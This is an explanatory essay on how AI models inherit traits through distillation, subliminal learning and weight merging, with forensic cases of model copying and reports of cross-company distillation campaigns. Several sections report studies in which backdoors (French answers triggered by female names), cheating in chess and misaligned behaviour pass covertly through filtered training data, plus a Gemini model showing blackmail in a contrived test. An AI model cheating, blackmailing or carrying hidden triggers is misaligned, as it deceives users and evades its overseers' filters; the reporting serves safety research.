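In 2024 a user of MiniCPM, an openly published Chinese model that can interpret images, accused the makers of another model, Llama3-V, of copying it. The Llama3-V developers replied that they had used only MiniCPM's tokeniser. The test that Zhang and Goldstein describe required a model to give the modern equivalents of rare ancient Chinese characters. MiniCPM's developers said that they had collected and labelled these characters themselves and had not published them, yet Llama3-V could read them too. Two of Llama3-V's developers then apologised and withdrew the model. The test was convincing because an unrelated model had almost no way of learning to read these characters, whereas agreement on common facts would have proved little.

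The origin of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is still disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means enlarging an existing model and training it further. The group compared how widely the weights were spread in each model's attention layers, and reported a correlation of 0.927. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim, saying that it had not made the model by further training another company's model, and that its developers had followed the licence terms of the open-source code they used.

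PDF, the fingerprint behind the accusation, was 99.6% accurate in the LeaFBench results that Zhang and Goldstein report. But LeaFBench contains no upcycled models, so this figure doesn't measure how well PDF can trace them to their source models. A correlation across a few dozen layers can also be high simply because the weights of both models change gradually with depth. To interpret the correlation of 0.927, we would need to know how often unrelated models of similar design score as high. MDIR is better suited to the question, since it correctly matched two upcycled Qwen models with the smaller models that their developers had started from. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE in the same comparison but still list it as a model of "unclear origin".

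## What does a model inherit when it is trained on another model's outputs?

A distilled student can inherit only what training recovers from its teacher's outputs. Experiments since 2025 have found that this sometimes includes traits the outputs don't visibly show, mostly when the student starts from the same base model as its teacher.

### Learning from probabilities or from text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A developer can train the student model on all of these probabilities or only on the tokens picked.

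With full probabilities, both models process the same text, and training reduces the gap between their lists at each position. The usual measure of this gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The loss is 0 when both models assign the same probability to every token.

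With sampled text, the developer needs only what the teacher wrote. If the teacher's next token was y, the loss is

loss = −ln q(y)

which is also the standard loss for fine-tuning.

Suppose the teacher gives "cat" 60%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%, and the student gives each word a third. The first loss is 0.20, and reducing it raises "cat", lowers "fox" and hardly changes "dog". If the teacher happens to write "cat", the second loss is 1.10, and reducing it lowers "dog" and "fox" equally, even though the teacher gives "dog" three times the probability of "fox".

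With unlimited samples, training on the teacher's sampled tokens would produce the same student as training on its full next-token probabilities, because the two losses differ on average only by a constant. But a long passage rarely occurs twice, so the student usually sees only one sampled token after each passage and learns little about the teacher's less likely choices. The full probabilities include those choices, but outsiders often can't get these probabilities, and using them requires the two models to have at least partly matching vocabularies.

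The student can also write the text itself while the teacher supplies probabilities for each position. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used this on-policy method with p and q swapped in the first formula. This swap mainly penalises the student for writing what the teacher would rarely write, so the student may drop some of the teacher's less common answers.

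### Good students can be poor copies

As with quantised copies, a student and its teacher can score the same but make different mistakes. If each answers 80% of questions correctly, they may agree on as few as 60%. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) therefore separates fidelity, the match between the student's predictions and the teacher's, from generalisation, the student's accuracy on new data. High fidelity was surprisingly hard to achieve. When the two models had the same design, the student could fail to match its teacher yet predict more accurately. But when the teacher was a large group of models, closer matching improved the student's accuracy.

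*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a similar gap in language models, where the correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and the student's performance was weak and statistically insignificant. A rise in a student's score is therefore poor evidence that it has inherited its teacher's particular way of answering.

### A preference passed on through numbers

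In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment, which goes as follows:

1. Give a model a system prompt such as "You love owls." This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers.
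3. Discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining replies, without the owl prompt. This is the student.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A control student trains on numbers the original model generated without the owl prompt. In the replication, each teacher wrote 30,000 replies, and each student trained on 10,000 of the replies that passed the filter.

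Cloud and colleagues found that students often acquired the teacher's preference for a particular animal. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when its trait was misaligned behaviour.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect for animals and then tested it with politicians. When the teacher's prompt favoured Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the number sequences of a teacher prompted to favour pandas from the control's, with an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

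Preferences transferred unevenly. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Chess opening moves carried preferences less well than numbers did, and Ministral 8B acquired almost none from either. The rate of proper one-animal answers among the Qwen students also fell from about 99% to 50%.

The base model also mattered in the original work. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference for owls passed between models made from the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

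### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one sufficiently small training step towards the teacher's outputs does not move it away from the teacher, whatever the training prompts are.

Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the table of how much each output on the unrelated prompts changes per unit change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jd. A student that reduces the squared difference changes its weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. To see how far this takes it in the teacher's direction, multiply the change by d:

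d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

The result is a square, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change in weights, d, has no effect on the unrelated outputs. If the teacher learned its trait in one small step of gradient descent, d also points towards lower loss on the trait, so the student usually gets slightly better at the trait without seeing an example of it.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0, and its output on an unrelated prompt is 3a − b. Learning the trait moves the teacher to a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, which raises this output to 0.1. A student trained on that output with a learning rate of 0.01 moves to a = 0.003 and b = −0.001. The student's b moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of their weight changes is still positive: 0.1 × 0.003 − 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0001.

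If the student instead starts at a = 1 and b = 0, its output is 3. It has to close a gap of −2.9, nearly all of which comes from its different starting point. Its weights change by −0.087 and 0.029, and the product is −0.0029, so this student moves away from the trait.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem covers only the first training step and guarantees nothing about a long run, especially if the teacher has moved far from the initial weights it shared with the student. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer runs on a small network with 13 outputs, ten for recognising handwritten digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images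 of random noise.

Across 100 runs, the students recognised 55% of digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. 78% of their training steps pointed towards better digit recognition, but only very slightly. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, yet the students matched the three outputs just as well. Two students can therefore copy a teacher equally closely on the training data and still differ widely in a trait that the data doesn't test.

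Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the mathematics to this set-up in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They find that a larger number of meaningless outputs transfers more of the skill, and that transfer fails when the models don't share a starting point.

### Is a shared start essential?

For language models, the answer seems to be no. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students on filtered numbers, using small Pythia and OLMo models whose starting weights and training data they could vary. They counted the students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student did:

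| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lower shares are well above chance. But the gains are small, and the medians exclude unsuccessful students. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability. A shared start is therefore better described as a large advantage than a requirement.

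Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when the student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities, and related pairs had no consistent advantage. Some of this transfer is probably ordinary distillation, because the teacher's probabilities included animal names even though the training text didn't mention animals. In one test that used only the teacher's ten or so most likely tokens, almost none of the preference passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one when animal names were excluded from the loss.

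Another dispute is whether transmission requires adapters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transmission peaked at intermediate adapter sizes and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues then observed transmission with full fine-tuning in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, so adapters are not always necessary, although they may be in larger models.

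Nief and colleagues also found that a Qwen student trained with its default system prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of replies when that prompt was present, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. A test that doesn't use the training prompt could easily miss an inherited trait.

Training settings can also hide the effect. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe tuned the settings for each model in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) and got Llama 3.1 students that named the teacher's animal almost every time. So the failure of Ministral 8B is weak evidence that some models are immune.

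### What carries the trait?

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier work on "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Leaving these positions out of training prevents most of the transfer of traits from teacher to student.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. For four of 16 animals, adding the corresponding shift directly to a Qwen model never produced the preference, and those four preferences didn't pass to students either.

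This would explain how training on numbers can give a student a preference for cats. The shift that makes a model favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it chooses, in a way specific to that model. A student with nearly the same weights can reproduce the numbers by learning the shift. Hadley and Gultepe's results support the idea that the link between cats and numbers is specific to each model. When they added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student, which should create more of these accidental links, transmission became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. But they found no such learned shift in students of prompted teachers, so Blank and colleagues' mechanism may not be the only one.

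Training on numbers can change a model's preferences even when no teacher model generated them. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers but skipped those that they calculated would push the model away from a chosen animal. This changed the models' stated favourite animal. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those made by the same recipe with different random settings.

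In some models the signal is cruder, and much of it lies in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random draws that matched only those frequencies. In Pythia models, 40–92% of the transmission survived, compared with 5–36% in OLMo.

A student can also fail to acquire a trait that its training data contains. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovered the teacher's system prompt from the data even when fine-tuning had barely changed the student. When preferences do transfer, students often acquire related ones as well, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

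### Can skills and backdoors pass this way?

Dubiński and colleagues tested more complex traits, always with a teacher and student from the same base model. In one experiment they trained a Qwen teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill that no model could learn from existing text. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary instructions, and a filter removed digits and words related to the task.

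A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. A student trained on sampled text learned to answer with four numbers but explained none of the variation. Whether a student learns a skill at all can therefore depend on whether it is trained on the teacher's probabilities or on sampled text.

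Sampled text was enough to pass on part of an easier skill, counting letters. Training a student on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. The student gained 32.5 points, or 48% of the teacher's 67.9-point advantage. If each later student acquired the same share of its own teacher's advantage, without selection or further training, the second student would score about 43% and the third about 35%, and the skill would soon be almost gone.

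One teacher was given a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on probabilities from that teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names. A student trained on a cheating teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of chess games that could be won only by cheating, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

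### Distillation between companies

A company can distil a rival's model through its public service, which is a case of horizontal transmission.

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported a smaller campaign that year but declined to name suspects (*Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it*).

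In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September, it had accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation. The alleged methods include secretly sending customers' requests to Claude and buying conversations from resellers (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Martindale considers purchased conversations harder to stop than direct querying (*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

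China's commerce ministry rejected a similar accusation by US agencies as groundless. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the ministry argued that distillation is a common, neutral technique that US companies also use, so calling it an attack is a double standard. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Some Western critics also see hypocrisy. Tangermann, in *Stealing from Thieves*, points out that Google trained Gemini on web material without its owners' permission.

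Even if the counts are right, they only measure how much text someone collected, which doesn't show how much a student inherited. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't show how large a part distillation plays in Chinese AI. The quantities are large enough to help a student, since as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model can do so, and DeepSeek's alleged total is 150 times that.

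If Moonshot did train Kimi on Claude's answers, some of Claude's behaviour may also have reached Cursor's Composer 2, which started from Kimi's weights.

### When a model gives the wrong name

Some models identify themselves as another company's product. DeepSeek's V3, for example, told some users in late 2024 that it was ChatGPT. Such mistakes are consistent with distillation, but a model can also pick up the name by accident from the many ChatGPT conversations on the web. Unless its developer trains it to give its own name, a model may well give the most common name for an AI assistant, whether or not it was distilled from that assistant.

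Suppose that, without such training, 90% of models distilled from ChatGPT and 60% of other models would sometimes call themselves ChatGPT. Making this mistake would then raise the odds that a model was distilled from ChatGPT by a factor of only 1.5. Giving the right name is also weak evidence against distillation, because a developer can replace the teacher's name throughout the training data or set a new one in the system prompt. Rare knowledge is much better evidence, such as knowledge of the unpublished ancient characters in the Llama3-V case.

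### Which traits need shared weights?

Skills, style and refusals can pass through both fine-tuning and distillation. A fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's traits and loses some in later training, whereas a distilled student starts with only those of its teacher's traits that their base models already shared, and acquires mainly what the chosen prompts bring out. If a developer distils a multilingual teacher on English prompts alone, the student may gain nothing from the teacher's French.

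A model inherits the arrangement of another model's weights only when the weights themselves are copied, so tests such as MDIR normally can't identify a distilled student's teacher. Backdoors can pass through either weights or outputs. Some survive repeated fine-tuning, but the French backdoor passed only partly through distillation, even into a student with the same base. A student from another family would probably learn a backdoor only if its training data included the trigger and the response together.

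Rivals who distil each other's models usually have different base models and access only to sampled text. Preferences hidden in numbers transfer least well under these conditions. Ordinary prose may transfer preferences more readily because it can convey more meaning than numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text.

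Subliminal learning is probably most important when a company uses one version of a model to write training data for another version of the same base model. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes three "hereditary traits" in a Gemini model after fine-tuning on example answers: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing examples that showed unwanted behaviour often worked surprisingly poorly. Subliminal learning could be one reason, though a filter may also miss some of the visible examples.

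## Does merging models work like genetic recombination?

A merged model takes weights from two or more parents, much as offspring receive some genes from each parent in genetic recombination. A distilled student may take traits from another lineage, but its starting weights come from one parent. Recombination can undo damage that simple copying can't, so if merging did the same, models could tolerate more copying errors. Merging can combine the parents' skills, but it usually blends their weights, whereas genes pass on whole.

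### How merging works

The simplest method takes a weighted average of two models' weights:

merged = λ × A + (1 − λ) × B

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets model A's share.

Task arithmetic works with changes instead. It subtracts the base model's weights from each fine-tuned model's weights, then adds the differences to the base:

merged = base + λ₁ × (A − base) + λ₂ × (B − base)

If both λs are ½, the merged model is the plain average of its parents. If both are 1, it receives each parent's changes in full. A negative λ subtracts a change, which can remove an unwanted skill.

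The parents' changes often interfere with one another. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, describe two causes. Sometimes one parent needs a large change to a weight that another parent altered only slightly and to no purpose, so averaging shrinks the useful change. Sometimes two parents move a weight in opposite directions. Their method, TIES, has three steps:

1. Trim: keep only the largest changes in each model and reset the rest to zero.
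2. Elect: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Merge: average only the changes with that sign, ignoring zeros, and add the result to the base.

Suppose a model has three weights and TIES keeps the two largest changes in each parent:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Model A | 2.8 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
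| Model B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Average | 2.2 | 1.35 | 3.25 |
| Task arithmetic (both λs = 1) | 2.4 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| TIES | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

A's changes are +0.8, +0.1 and +0.4, and B's are −0.4, +0.6 and +0.1. Trimming removes the two changes of 0.1. The parents' changes to the first weight have opposite signs and add up to +0.4, so TIES keeps A's positive change and discards B's negative one. The merged model has A's first and third weights and B's second. TIES would have averaged the parents' changes to a weight only if both were large and in the same direction.

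Trimming has surprisingly little effect on performance. When Yadav and colleagues kept only the largest 20% of changes in each of eleven specialist models, the models performed about as well as before. Another method, DARE, deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, multiplying them by 10 if it deletes 90%.

Merging specialist models can lower performance. In one test with the language model T5-large, specialists scored an average of 88.8 on their own tasks. Averaging their weights produced a single model that scored 59.6, and the TIES merging method raised this to 76.9. A model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1, so nearly all of the loss came from merging rather than from using one model for every task.

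### Why merging usually needs a common ancestor

The order of the units within a layer of a neural network is arbitrary, and a layer of 10 units has about 3.6 million possible orders. Suppose a tiny network has one unit that responds to cats and one that responds to dogs, and a second network has the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks work equally well. If someone averages their weights, each unit responds half to cats and half to dogs, and the merged network can't tell cats from dogs.

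Fine-tuning largely avoids this problem because each unit starts with the role it had in the base model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, also give a reason based on distance. If d is the distance between two models' weights and L is the sharpest curvature of the loss, then

loss of the average − average loss of the parents ≤ (L / 8) × d²

Halving the distance between the parents therefore cuts the worst possible damage to a quarter. Models fine-tuned from the same base are usually close together, often within the same low-loss basin, whereas separately trained models are far apart.

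*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averaging the weights of separately pretrained models, which have no common ancestor, produced models that performed close to random guessing. When the models had continued training from a shared starting point, averaging their weights worked slightly better than running them all and combining their predictions. Researchers can try to match up the units of unrelated networks before averaging them, though earlier work cited in the paper found that distillation gave better results.

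Even models fine-tuned from the same base can become impractical to merge if they move too far from it, as Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) note in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*. They suggest that models could form species, groups whose members can merge with one another but not with outsiders. They also expect selection to keep models compatible if they evolve together, because a model that can't merge would leave no useful offspring, but they have not tested this.

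### Adapters as exchangeable parts

Users can swap one adapter on a base model for another, such as a legal adapter for a medical one. They can also combine adapters by adding up the changes that each makes. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) reviews methods including LoraHub, which takes a weighted average of several adapters and adjusts the proportions according to how well the result does on sample data.

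Averaging LoRA adapters can cancel out their changes if each adapter's two thin tables are averaged separately. The change an adapter makes is the product of its two tables. If each table were a single number, one adapter might store 2 × 3 and another (−2) × (−3). Both make the same change, 6, but the first numbers average to 0 and so do the second, so the combined adapter does nothing. Averaging the products avoids this. Another method, KnOTS, expresses all the adapters' changes in terms of a shared set of directions before merging them.

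Even well-merged adapters lose some performance. Yadav and colleagues merged a different type of adapter, called (IA)³, which rescales a model's internal signals. The separate adapters averaged 71.4 on their own tasks, and the TIES merge scored 66.4.

Replacing the base model is a bigger problem, because an adapter is a set of changes to particular weights. If the new base has layers of a different size, the adapter won't fit. If the sizes match but the new base was trained separately, the adapter will alter units that have other roles, and the skill it added will probably be lost. An adapter is more likely to work on a fine-tuned version of its old base. This is equivalent to task arithmetic with both λs set to 1, so the adapter's changes and those from fine-tuning may coexist or interfere.

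When an adapter can't move to a new base model, its developer can train another on the same data. The new adapter learns the skill from that data and inherits none of the old adapter's weights. Most of Qwen's recorded derivatives are adapters, so tens of thousands of them could fail to transfer to each separately trained generation of Qwen.

### What happens when researchers select among merges?

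Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, used an evolutionary algorithm to find good settings for merging three parent models. One was a Japanese model and two were English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. The algorithm proposed settings, scored each resulting merge on 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese, and then proposed more settings close to the best ones. After 1,000 trials, they tested the best-scoring merge on 250 other problems. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

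| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% |
| Mathematics parents | 18.4% and 30.0% |
| TIES merge, standard settings | 4.4% |
| TIES merge with DARE, standard settings | 35.2% |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the same 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| Evolved merge | 52.0% |

The evolved merge solved some problems that none of its three parents could solve. Part of its gain probably comes from explaining its answers in Japanese, since the test gave the mathematics models no credit for correct reasoning in English. But solving the problems and explaining them in Japanese still combines two parents' skills. Ordinary TIES did poorly, which shows how much the result depends on the settings.

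Sakana AI (2024) reports that mergekit, a popular merging toolkit, has since adopted the method. Testing the candidates takes a lot of compute, and *Model Merging* (2026) describes a version called MERGE³ that needs less. Merging a mathematics model with models for three other languages using MERGE³ gave accuracy 10–20% higher than standard merging.

Akiba and colleagues mostly evolved a merging recipe while the parent models stayed the same. In Abrantes and colleagues' M2N2, successful merges become parents themselves. M2N2 also borrows competition and mate choice from biology. Models compete by sharing the credit for each question, so if five models solve it, each gets a fifth of a point. This rewards a model for solving what others can't. For mate choice, the algorithm picks one parent for its overall score and a second that does well where the first does badly.

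M2N2 also picks a random split point in the list of weights and mixes the parents in different proportions on either side. In one experiment, it evolved small networks that recognise handwritten digits, starting from random weights and adding random mutations. These networks were about as accurate as those from a standard evolutionary algorithm, which took 15 times as long.

For language models, Abrantes and colleagues started from two fine-tunes of Llama 2, one for mathematics and one for tasks such as online shopping. They selected on both skills:

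| Model | Mathematics | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 merge | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without mate choice | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without a split point | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |

The merged model had the best average, but it kept 98% of one parent's shopping score and only 54% of the other's mathematics score. Mate choice added half a point, which is within the variation between runs.

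Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, evolved the tests along with the models. They started with at least three fine-tunes of one base model, such as specialists in code, mathematics and general instructions. They merged random pairs and altered the offspring with random noise, while a large language model kept writing new problems suited to the population's current ability. Selection favoured models that performed well and differed from those that performed better.

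Dai and colleagues judged the final group by coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one member answered correctly, even if there was no way to tell which member was right. Across four model families, three evolved models covered 4.0 points more than three hand-picked experts on average, with differences ranging from −0.2 to +9.7 points. When the evolved group had to settle on one answer, it beat the experts by 11.7 points in the DeepSeek family but fell slightly behind them in Qwen2 and Qwen3. They acknowledge that the method mainly recombines knowledge already in the starting models.

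*EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with ten adapter-trained versions, or experts, of a small Qwen model. A neural network learned from earlier trials which merging proportions to try next, and the best merges became the parents for another round. Selection used 200 sample questions for most tasks. When a separate merge was evolved for each task, the score on school mathematics rose to 43.4%, from 32.5% for the best expert, and the score on problems about networks of connected points rose from 37.6% to 53.7%. A single merge for all eight tasks did less well, averaging 35.5% on the test questions, compared with 32.7% for the base model and 37.3% for the best expert, which may be a different expert for each task. More rounds improved the results, so some gains built up over generations of merges.

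Merging without this kind of selection achieves much less. Hitit and colleagues merged random subsets of 12 public fine-tunes for each of four base models and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably beat the base and the individual fine-tunes, usually by less than 1%. Their TIES merges stayed close to the base model, but they had scaled the TIES changes down to a tenth of their size, which would tend to have that effect anyway. The fine-tunes also overlapped in purpose, so they had fewer distinct skills to combine than the specialists in the other experiments.

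*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (Kruijssen, 2026) tests mutation rather than merging. Kruijssen set recombination aside as less suitable for AI because models don't usually produce offspring by combining their weights. The experiments repeatedly added random mutations to the coefficients of a group of models and tested them on artificial linear regression problems. After about 80% of sudden changes in the problem, the best model was a mutated one, which supports keeping a varied population when conditions change unpredictably.

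### Can merging repair damaged copies?

Suppose two genomes of 100 sites each carry one harmful mutation, at site 20 in the first and site 70 in the second. If they swap everything beyond a random point, that point has about a 51% chance of falling between the two mutations. If it does, one offspring has neither mutation and the other has both. The total number of mutations is the same, but selection can now favour the mutation-free genome. Recombination can therefore restore the best type after Muller's ratchet has eliminated it.

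Szilágyi and colleagues cite an estimate that recombination within early genomes may have shifted the error threshold by about 30%. In Eigen's simplest example, that would raise the length of the longest sequence that could be sustained from 100 sites to about 130.

Unlike genetic recombination, averaging shrinks each error without removing it. Suppose two models each have one weight that is wrong by 1 unit, in different places, and that the harm grows with the square of the error. Their average has two weights that are each wrong by ½, so the harm is ¼ + ¼ = ½, compared with 1 for each parent. The merged model is therefore better than both parents without any selection. With n such models, the harm falls to 1/n.

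Developers already use this effect within a single training run. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six versions of a model, saved about 1.6 billion training tokens apart, with more weight on the recent ones. The average was consistently better than any of the six. This is closer to averaging repeated measurements than to mating, since all six versions come from one lineage.

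However, averaging dilutes improvements as well as errors. A useful change found in one of ten models is only a tenth of its original size in their average. Task arithmetic can pass it on at full size, but it does the same for harmful changes. Recombination followed by selection can keep useful changes and discard harmful ones.

Blending also reduces variation. If a weight varies independently among models, averaging random pairs halves its variance, and five rounds leave about 3% of it. Darwin's critics raised this objection to his theory when biologists thought inheritance worked by blending. Genetic inheritance avoids this problem because genes don't blend, so a variant whose effect is hidden in one generation can show up again in the next.

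Abrantes and colleagues found a similar loss in their digit experiments. A simple genetic algorithm improved faster at first with merging than with mutation alone, but it then settled on a worse solution because its population had become too uniform. M2N2 avoided this through competition, which preserved models with unusual strengths.

Some merging methods pass on weights without blending them, as TIES did with every weight in the three-weight example. Developers can also build a model by stacking complete layers from different parents. This leaves each layer unchanged, whereas Akiba and colleagues compare mixing weights to blending red and blue into purple. But a stacked layer may receive signals unlike those it was trained on. A stack made with standard settings got none of the Japanese mathematics problems right, and an evolved stack got 36.4%, well below the 52.0% for mixed weights. When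 organisms of one species exchange versions of a gene, the new version usually fits because it does much the same job in the same place, but layers from different positions in different models aren't guaranteed to fit together.

Merging can reduce random damage and combine skills that arose in different lineages, but the 30% estimate doesn't apply to merging. That estimate is for strings of separate sites, and none of these merging experiments measured how much copying error a population of models could tolerate. The split-point result suggests that passing on parts of a model more separately may help, but the gain was only about two points.

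Merging may also be too uncommon to have much effect on public models as a whole. Laufer and colleagues, who liken merging to sexual reproduction, found merges "considerably more rare" than other derivatives on Hugging Face, so most recorded lineages are effectively asexual. If merging became common, nearly all the separate family trees might join into one network, making ancestry harder to trace.

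### Can unsafe traits spread through merges?

Jiang and colleagues warn that a merged model may inherit biases, private information or unsafe behaviour from its sources. Selecting models on a narrow test wouldn't necessarily remove these, because traits can survive a merge even when nobody selects for them. Abrantes and colleagues saw a harmless example when they merged image generators and used only Japanese captions to choose which merged models to keep. The final model could still process English, which several of its parents had learned.

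A hidden fault in one parent could persist in the same way. Plain averaging might weaken it, while methods that pass on large changes intact might preserve it. But Hitit and colleagues cite research in which averaging weights made models more resistant to attempts to bypass their safeguards.

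## Can repeated training on a model's own filtered outputs accumulate improvements?

A developer can also train a model on its own answers after discarding the bad ones. If the next version answers better, it also writes better training data for the version after that. But copying loses some information in every round, so the model improves only if the filtering more than makes up for that loss.

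### What happens without a filter?

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the outputs of the one before, and called the result model collapse. Rare kinds of output disappear first. Later models produce less and less variety and drift from the original data.

The simplest example uses a bell curve as the "model". Draw n numbers from the curve, fit a new curve to them, draw n numbers from that, and so on. Any n numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the spread around their average tends to be too small:

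expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations.

Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays constant, as *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) notes, but the variance in each run still goes to zero because the errors multiply. If the variance rises by half in one generation and falls by half in the next, it ends at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original value. A few runs with very large variance keep the average constant while the variance of a typical run shrinks.

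Model collapse can be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to n, the number of samples used to train each generation. The paper also studied a model that learns only how often each word occurs. In that model, a word that occurs λ times in the original data has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k) of surviving k generations. For a word that occurs 10 times, this lower bound is about 63% for 10 generations and 10% for 100.

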